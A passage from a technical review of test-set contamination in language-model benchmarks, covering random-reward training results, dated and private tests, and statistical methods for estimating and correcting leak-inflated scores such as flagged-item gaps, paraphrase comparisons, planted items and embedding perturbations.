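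The gains from wrong labels have a more ordinary explanation, which is that some of the labels were right. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the labels that Shao and colleagues had used and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were correct. After they removed these, training on wrong labels gave a MATH-500 score 9 points lower than training on correct ones, and no better than rewarding any boxed answer. Using random numbers as labels made the model worse than before training. But a response almost never matches a random number, so these labels almost never produce a reward, unlike a coin toss. The coin-toss result therefore still needs explaining.

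Models can tolerate wrong labels outside mathematics too. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama did worse on the same subjects once half the labels were wrong, as did Qwen on graph problems.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against contamination as the sole explanation. It used newly generated arithmetic problems to compare two versions of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from soon after its developers switched to a more selective, task-focused mixture. The study trained each version 16 times, giving both the same responses and the same random rewards.

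| Responses written by | Version trained | Score before | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later version | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The problems were new, so leaked questions can't explain these gains. A third version, from later in the second stage of training, rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when random tokens replaced the questions, as long as the prompt still included the instruction to solve a maths problem. Without that instruction, it never exceeded 23%.

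The best runs exaggerate the effect, though. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points, while the average gain was 4.5. Random updates will sometimes push a model in a useful direction, and only a test with known answers can identify those runs. The result shows that random rewards can bring out an ability without a leak, but not how much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500 arose this way.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls the question open because the studies differ in their models, prompts and clipping. That seems right for the cause of the gains, but the evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen MATH-500 is much stronger. Whatever caused the gains, a Qwen model's higher score on MATH-500 is poor evidence that a training method teaches reasoning. Shao and colleagues say in the 2026 revision of their abstract that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

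### Tests that stay new

One way to avoid such disputes is to test models only on questions published after their training data were collected. AIME provides a new exam every year, and LiveMathBench releases dated versions. Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, while the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Random and wrong rewards had each added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. Zhu and Kang included AIME 2025 and the 2024 AMC for the same reason. In their 2026 results, training on wrong labels led to scores 10 points lower on the AIME exams and 8.5 points lower on the AMC exams than training on correct labels.

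A dated test is uncontaminated only for models older than the test. AIME 2025 came out after Qwen2.5, but a model trained in 2026 may well have been trained on its questions. Developers can also tune on a new benchmark as soon as it is public, as they could with IFBench. Annual exams are short, so their scores are imprecise. On a 30-question exam, each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points. Difficulty also changes from year to year, so a drop in a model's score from one exam to the next is stronger evidence of contamination if comparable models' scores don't drop too.

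Generated problems such as Wu and colleagues' calculations never run out, but they cover a narrow range, and a model can learn the generator's patterns.

Keeping a test private protects it for longer. Zhang, Da and colleagues withheld GSM1k and promised to release it by June 2025, or earlier if three open models with different origins reached 95%. To test closed models, however, they had to send the questions to the companies that run them. They thought the companies were unlikely to train on the questions, but kept some problems in reserve in case they did. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for errors or judging whether they are as hard as the old ones.

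Unsolved problems are a stronger test than newly written questions, because there is no answer that could have leaked into the training data. AI systems solved many open problems in mathematics in 2026, which is strong evidence of ability beyond memory. However, the models may have learned the necessary techniques from related work, and a solution doesn't show which training data made it possible.

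## How much does leaked material raise a score, and can the score be corrected?

Finding a test question in the training data doesn't show how much the leak affected the score. The model might have answered correctly anyway, or got the question wrong despite the leak. Ideally, we would compare the model's score with the score it would have had if its developers had removed the test items before training. Researchers can't observe that second score for most existing models, so they have to estimate it.

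### Comparing flagged and unflagged items

The simplest estimate needs only a list of the test items that a search has flagged. OpenAI used it for GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, call it the estimated performance gain:

estimated gain = (score on all items) − (score on unflagged items)

The estimated gain from leaked material is the overall score minus the score on unflagged items. If the search flags a share c of the items, this gain equals c times the difference between the scores on flagged and unflagged items. Suppose it flags 40 of 100 questions, and the model gets 32 of those right and 36 of the other 60. The model scores 68% overall and 60% on the unflagged questions, so the estimated gain is 8 points. OpenAI flagged 29% of PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, and GPT-3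 scored 3 points lower on the rest than on the full test, so it must have scored about 10 points higher on flagged items than on unflagged ones.

The estimate is biased if the flagged items would have been easier or harder without any leak:

estimated gain = true gain + c × (clean score on flagged items − clean score on unflagged items)

In the example, the model might have scored 80% on the flagged questions even without the leak, because they are easy. The true gain would then be zero, and the estimated gain of 8 points would come entirely from the difference in difficulty. If the flagged questions are hard instead, the leak might have raised the number of correct answers from 16 to 24 out of 40. The model would then score 60% on both groups, so the estimated gain would be zero, although the leak added 8 points to the overall score.

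The estimate is also too low if training on leaked items also improves the model's answers to other items. In Spiesberger and colleagues' MuSR experiment, for example, training on exact copies of half the test raised scores on both halves by more than 21 points, but this method would have estimated the gain at 0.3 points.

### Choosing the threshold

The estimated gain also depends on how much overlap counts as a leak. If the threshold is very low, the search flags items for chance matches such as "a mosaic with chips of", and these can hide the effect of real leaks. Singh and colleagues propose choosing the threshold separately for each model and benchmark, by taking the one with the highest value of

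z = estimated gain / (σ / √N)

Here σ is the standard deviation of item scores on the whole benchmark and N is the number of unflagged items. Dividing by the standard error favours thresholds that leave many items unflagged, because an estimate from only a few such items is unreliable.

Singh and colleagues tested four measures of overlap on 13 benchmarks with models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families. Using the measure that counted only the longest shared run of text, they found significant gains on ten of the benchmarks. For the largest Llama 1 model, the estimated gains reached 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard and 18 on HumanEval. They concluded that developers had often underestimated the effect of contamination, partly because n-grams longer than eight tokens missed many relevant matches.

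However, these estimates may be too high, because choosing the threshold with the strongest result favours thresholds that look good by luck or that happen to separate easy items from hard ones. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the second risk, and that their evidence is only correlational.

One of Singh and colleagues' examples is doubtful. A GSM8K problem about "57 cars and 73 motorcycles" matched a training text that contained "cars and 73 motorcycles". The two larger Llama models solved the problem and the two smaller ones didn't, and they think the match is unlikely to be a false positive. But the matching fragment contains neither the question nor the answer, so it is hard to see how it would have helped.

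Meta largely followed this approach in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), measuring the share of an item's tokens that lay in 8-grams from the pretraining data. It chose one threshold per benchmark for all three model sizes. The last three columns give the estimated gain in points.

| Benchmark | Items flagged | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 95% | 26.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
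| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
| PIQA | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Natural Questions | 52% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 41% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

Natural Questions and PIQA have about the same share of flagged items, but the estimate for PIQA is five to ten times as large. The 41-point estimate for BIG-Bench Hard is hard to believe because it depends on the 5% of items that the search left unflagged, which may come mainly from a few of the harder tasks.

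The HellaSwag estimate has another possible explanation. The test is usually scored by checking which ending of a passage the model assigns the highest probability. Singh and colleagues suggest that any training text sharing a phrase with the correct ending could make that ending more probable, even if the question itself never leaked.

Meta could not produce a usable estimate for MMLU, HumanEval or MBPP because so many items had high 8-gram overlap. Researchers still use the method on MMLU, as in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026).

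### Comparing a question with its own rewrites

Comparing a model's scores on public questions and on paraphrases of them largely avoids the problem of difficulty. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested this approach on Llama 2 models with known leaks. They measured how much better each model did on the original questions than on the paraphrases, then subtracted the same difference for a clean base model. The result was 18.7 points for models trained on the test set and −1.2 points for models trained only on the legitimate training split.

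Subtracting the base model's difference matters because rewording can change how hard a question is. On HellaSwag, even clean models scored about 21 points higher on the original questions than on the reworded versions.

But comparing scores on original and rewritten questions detects only the part of a gain that depends on the original wording. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) fine-tuned four models on the original wording of 100 test questions, repeating the training with four random seeds. Relative to questions that had not leaked, accuracy on the leaked questions rose by 25 points in the original wording and by 19 points in rewrites the models had never seen, so the comparison would have shown a gain of only about 6 points. They estimate that it would have missed 76% of the effect, though the 95% interval runs from 50% to 113%.

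Finding no difference between a model's scores on original and reworded questions is weak evidence that the model is uncontaminated. Opoku and Banahene tested five open models on GSM8K and found no clear advantage for the original wording in any of them. One was Phi-3-mini, from a family that mostly did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Both results could be right, since a model can overfit to GSM8K's kind of problem without depending on the exact wording.

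### Training with and without the leak

The most direct method is to train the same model twice, once with the test items and once without. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, did this with two sizes each of Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (1 and 4 billion):

1. They continued each base model's pretraining on 25 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics.
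2. For one copy of each model, they inserted five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test items at random places in the first 2 billion tokens.
3. They then trained both copies on clean post-training data, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.
4. They compared the scores of the two copies before and after this last step.

The contaminated models' scores rose sharply when they were trained on the test items, then fell back as training continued. By the end of the 25 billion tokens, there was almost no gap between the contaminated and clean models. Clean post-training widened the gap again, to about 4 points at most. It exceeded 2 points in every reported case except the smallest Qwen model after supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K.

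The estimates from Singh and colleagues and from Meta are for base models, so both could miss a gain that appears after post-training. Kocyigit and Yildirim's results also suggest that an early leak, of the kind that the Hubble models seemed to forget, may still affect the score after instruction tuning.

One possible reason is that the leaked copies, the supervised fine-tuning and the final test all used the same prompt. This may have made it easier for the model to use what it had learned from the leak.

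To find out whether the gap reflected a real improvement, Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested the models on GSM-Plus, which consists of altered GSM8K problems, and on HumanEval. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models had a larger advantage on the leaked tests but not on these controls. After reinforcement learning, they had an advantage on both, though a smaller one on the controls. For mathematics, the gap-difference measure summarises the comparison:

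d = (contaminated − clean score on GSM8K) − (contaminated − clean score on GSM-Plus)

If the contaminated model leads by 3 points on GSM8K and by 1 point on GSM-Plus, d is 2. A positive value means the leak helped more on the leaked test than on the control. After supervised fine-tuning, d increased with model size, but after reinforcement learning it decreased and became negative for larger models. Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that reinforcement learning turns some of the leaked material into more general ability.

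That is possible, but GSM-Plus isn't a fully independent control. Its problems are edited versions of GSM8K problems, so a model that has seen the originals may do better on them without being better at arithmetic in general. The HumanEval result is better evidence in this respect, although Kocyigit and Yildirim point out that HumanEval and MBPP differ in difficulty, and they report coding results only for the larger models.

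The gaps are also small compared with the uncertainty. If two models both score around 50% on GSM8K, the formula that Kocyigit and Yildirim use gives a 95% interval of about ±3.8 points for the difference. A 2-point gap in one model could easily be chance. Most of the gaps point the same way, which is more persuasive than any one of them. The interval leaves out variation between training runs, because Kocyigit and Yildirim did not repeat the training with different random seeds.

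The clean models may not be an ideal baseline either. About a quarter of the 25 billion tokens came from OpenMathInstruct, so both the clean and contaminated models were trained on many problems like GSM8K's, and the leaked items may have raised scores less as a result. If Qwen2.5's original training data already included GSM8K's test items, the experiment measures only the effect of five more copies. No model had more than 4 billion parameters, so it is also unclear how far the results apply to leading models.

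### Planting test items to calibrate a correction

Training a large model twice just to measure contamination is usually too expensive. Wei, Li and colleagues propose that developers instead plant some test items in their training data, with the number of copies chosen at random. Because the developers know which of these items the model has seen, they can learn how a detector responds to leaked items, then use the detector to correct the scores on other items.

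The correction uses three numbers for each test item i:

- yᵢ is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if not.
- mᵢ is the estimated probability that the item leaked. It comes from a likelihood score such as Min-K%++, converted to a probability with a two-parameter curve fitted to the planted items.
- qᵢ is the estimated probability that the model would have answered correctly without a leak. It comes from another language model's confidence in the correct answer, adjusted using items known to be clean.

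For a test of n items, the main estimators are:

naive = (1/n) · Σ yᵢ

weighted = Σ (1 − mᵢ) yᵢ / Σ (1 − mᵢ)

combined = (1/n) · Σ [mᵢ qᵢ + (1 − mᵢ) yᵢ]

The naive estimate is the ordinary score. The weighted estimate gives less weight to items that probably leaked. The combined estimate keeps all the items but moves each result towards a prediction of how the model would have done without a leak, moving it further the more likely the item is to have leaked. The table gives a worked example for a four-item test.

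| Item | yᵢ | mᵢ | qᵢ | Weight (1 − mᵢ) | Value in the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.60 |

The naive estimate is 3/4, or 0.75. The weighted estimate is 1.2/2.1, or about 0.57, because items 1 and 4 now have little weight. The combined estimate is lower, at 1.98/4, or 0.495, because items 1 and 4 have full weight again and the model would probably have got at least one of them wrong without the leak. A fourth estimator ignores the actual answers and averages the qᵢ, which gives 0.475.

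Wei, Li and colleagues tested the estimators on the Hubble models, where a clean twin provides the score without leakage. They repeatedly drew tests of 500 MMLU items, 30% of them leaked. The table shows the root-mean-square error in points. In the last two columns, the leaked items had 64 or 256 copies and were chosen for being easy or hard for the clean twin. The "threshold rule" is Singh and colleagues' method, applied to Min-K%++ scores instead of n-gram overlap.

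| Estimator | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies | Easy items leaked | Hard items leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| Threshold rule | 7.4 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 14.8 | 15.3 |
| Weighted | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 22.3 |
| Average of qᵢ | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 15.4 |

When items leaked at random and in many copies, the combined estimate reduced the error from 13.1 points to 1.8. With a single copy, correction helped little or made the score less accurate. Detectors can barely recognise items that leaked only once, but the uncorrected score was off by less than 2 points in that case.

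Whether correction helps still depends on how hard the leaked items are. If they are easy, the model would have answered most of them correctly anyway, and every correction makes the score less accurate. If they are hard, giving them less weight leaves an easier test, so the weighted estimate is still 22 points off, and even the best estimate is off by more than 10. A developer who doesn't know whether the leaked items are easy or hard can't be sure that correction will help.

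The threshold rule did well on MMLU when many copies had leaked at random, but on PIQA and HellaSwag it was less accurate than leaving the score uncorrected, at every level of random contamination. It often flagged around 60% of the items when only 30% had leaked. This supports the suspicion that choosing a threshold by the size of the apparent gain can greatly overstate contamination.

The simulation is somewhat easier for the new estimators than real use would be. Wei, Li and colleagues took the results for clean items from the clean twin, which removed the random differences between two training runs. They also tested only exact copies, so the method may miss paraphrases. They did not test models after post-training, which Kocyigit and Yildirim found can change the effect of a leak, so developers should probably recalibrate the correction on the finished model.

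### What planting requires of developers

Developers have to plant the items before or during training, randomise them and record which ones they used. They also need test items they know the model has not seen. These may be difficult to find for a well-known benchmark, because its questions could already be in the web text. Outsiders can apply the correction only if the developer publishes the record and provides token probabilities.

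The weighted estimator needed only about ten planted items to calibrate its detector, because the calibration curve has just two parameters. Predicting the clean answers required several hundred examples.

Developers may not need to plant items from every benchmark if contamination is heavy. When many copies had leaked, a detector calibrated on planted Wikipedia passages reduced the error on MMLU from 13.1 points to 5.5, while one calibrated on MMLU itself reduced it to 4.7. But when each item had leaked only once, the Wikipedia detector doubled the error, from 1.8 points to 3.6. A developer would therefore want to know roughly how heavy the contamination is before using a detector calibrated on another source.

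The method also leaves out spillover, the benefit leaked items bring to other items. Wei, Li and colleagues regard spillover as part of generalisation, so they think it needs no correction. By their definition, the MuSR gain on the half without copies would count as real ability, even though it didn't carry over to the control benchmark.

### Correcting the model's answers during the test

Another approach intervenes while the model answers, without changing the test or the model's parameters. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, make tiny changes to the embeddings of the question's tokens. A small network learns which changes bring the contaminated model's output closer to that of a less contaminated reference, usually the model before fine-tuning. A limit on the size of each change is meant to preserve the question's meaning.

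They fine-tuned models on general instruction data plus leaked items from MMLU or TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions), repeating each leaked item three times. The table gives accuracy on the leaked items.

| Model and test | Clean model | Contaminated model | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 47.4 | 98.6 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 57.6 | 92.1 | 74.1 |
| Mistral 7B, TruthfulQA | 28.7 | 97.6 | 53.3 |
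| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 45.1 | 89.2 | 45.8 |

The correction removed most of the inflation in three of these cases and about half in the fourth. It also lowered scores by about 1 to 4 points on a benchmark that had not leaked. An older method that rewrites the question before it is given to the model did much worse, lowering Llama's TruthfulQA score only from 98.6 to 94.3. That fits Opoku and Banahene's finding that most of the gain from a leak remains after the questions are reworded.

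The method needs full access to the model and a suitable reference, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. It may also remove real improvements, because it trains the contaminated model's output to resemble that of a model without the fine-tuning. The experiments are not a strong test of this, since the clean models had learned only from general instruction data, not from data meant to improve their scores on these benchmarks.

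An evaluator also has to set a limit on how much the embeddings can change. For Llama 3 on MMLU, tripling the limit reduced the gap between the corrected score and the clean model's from 16.5 points to 3.4, but increased the drop in the score on the other benchmark from 4.1 points to 7.0. Chai and colleagues could see which limit worked better because they had trained a clean model to compare against. Without one, an evaluator would have two corrected scores at least 13 points apart and no direct way to tell which was more accurate.
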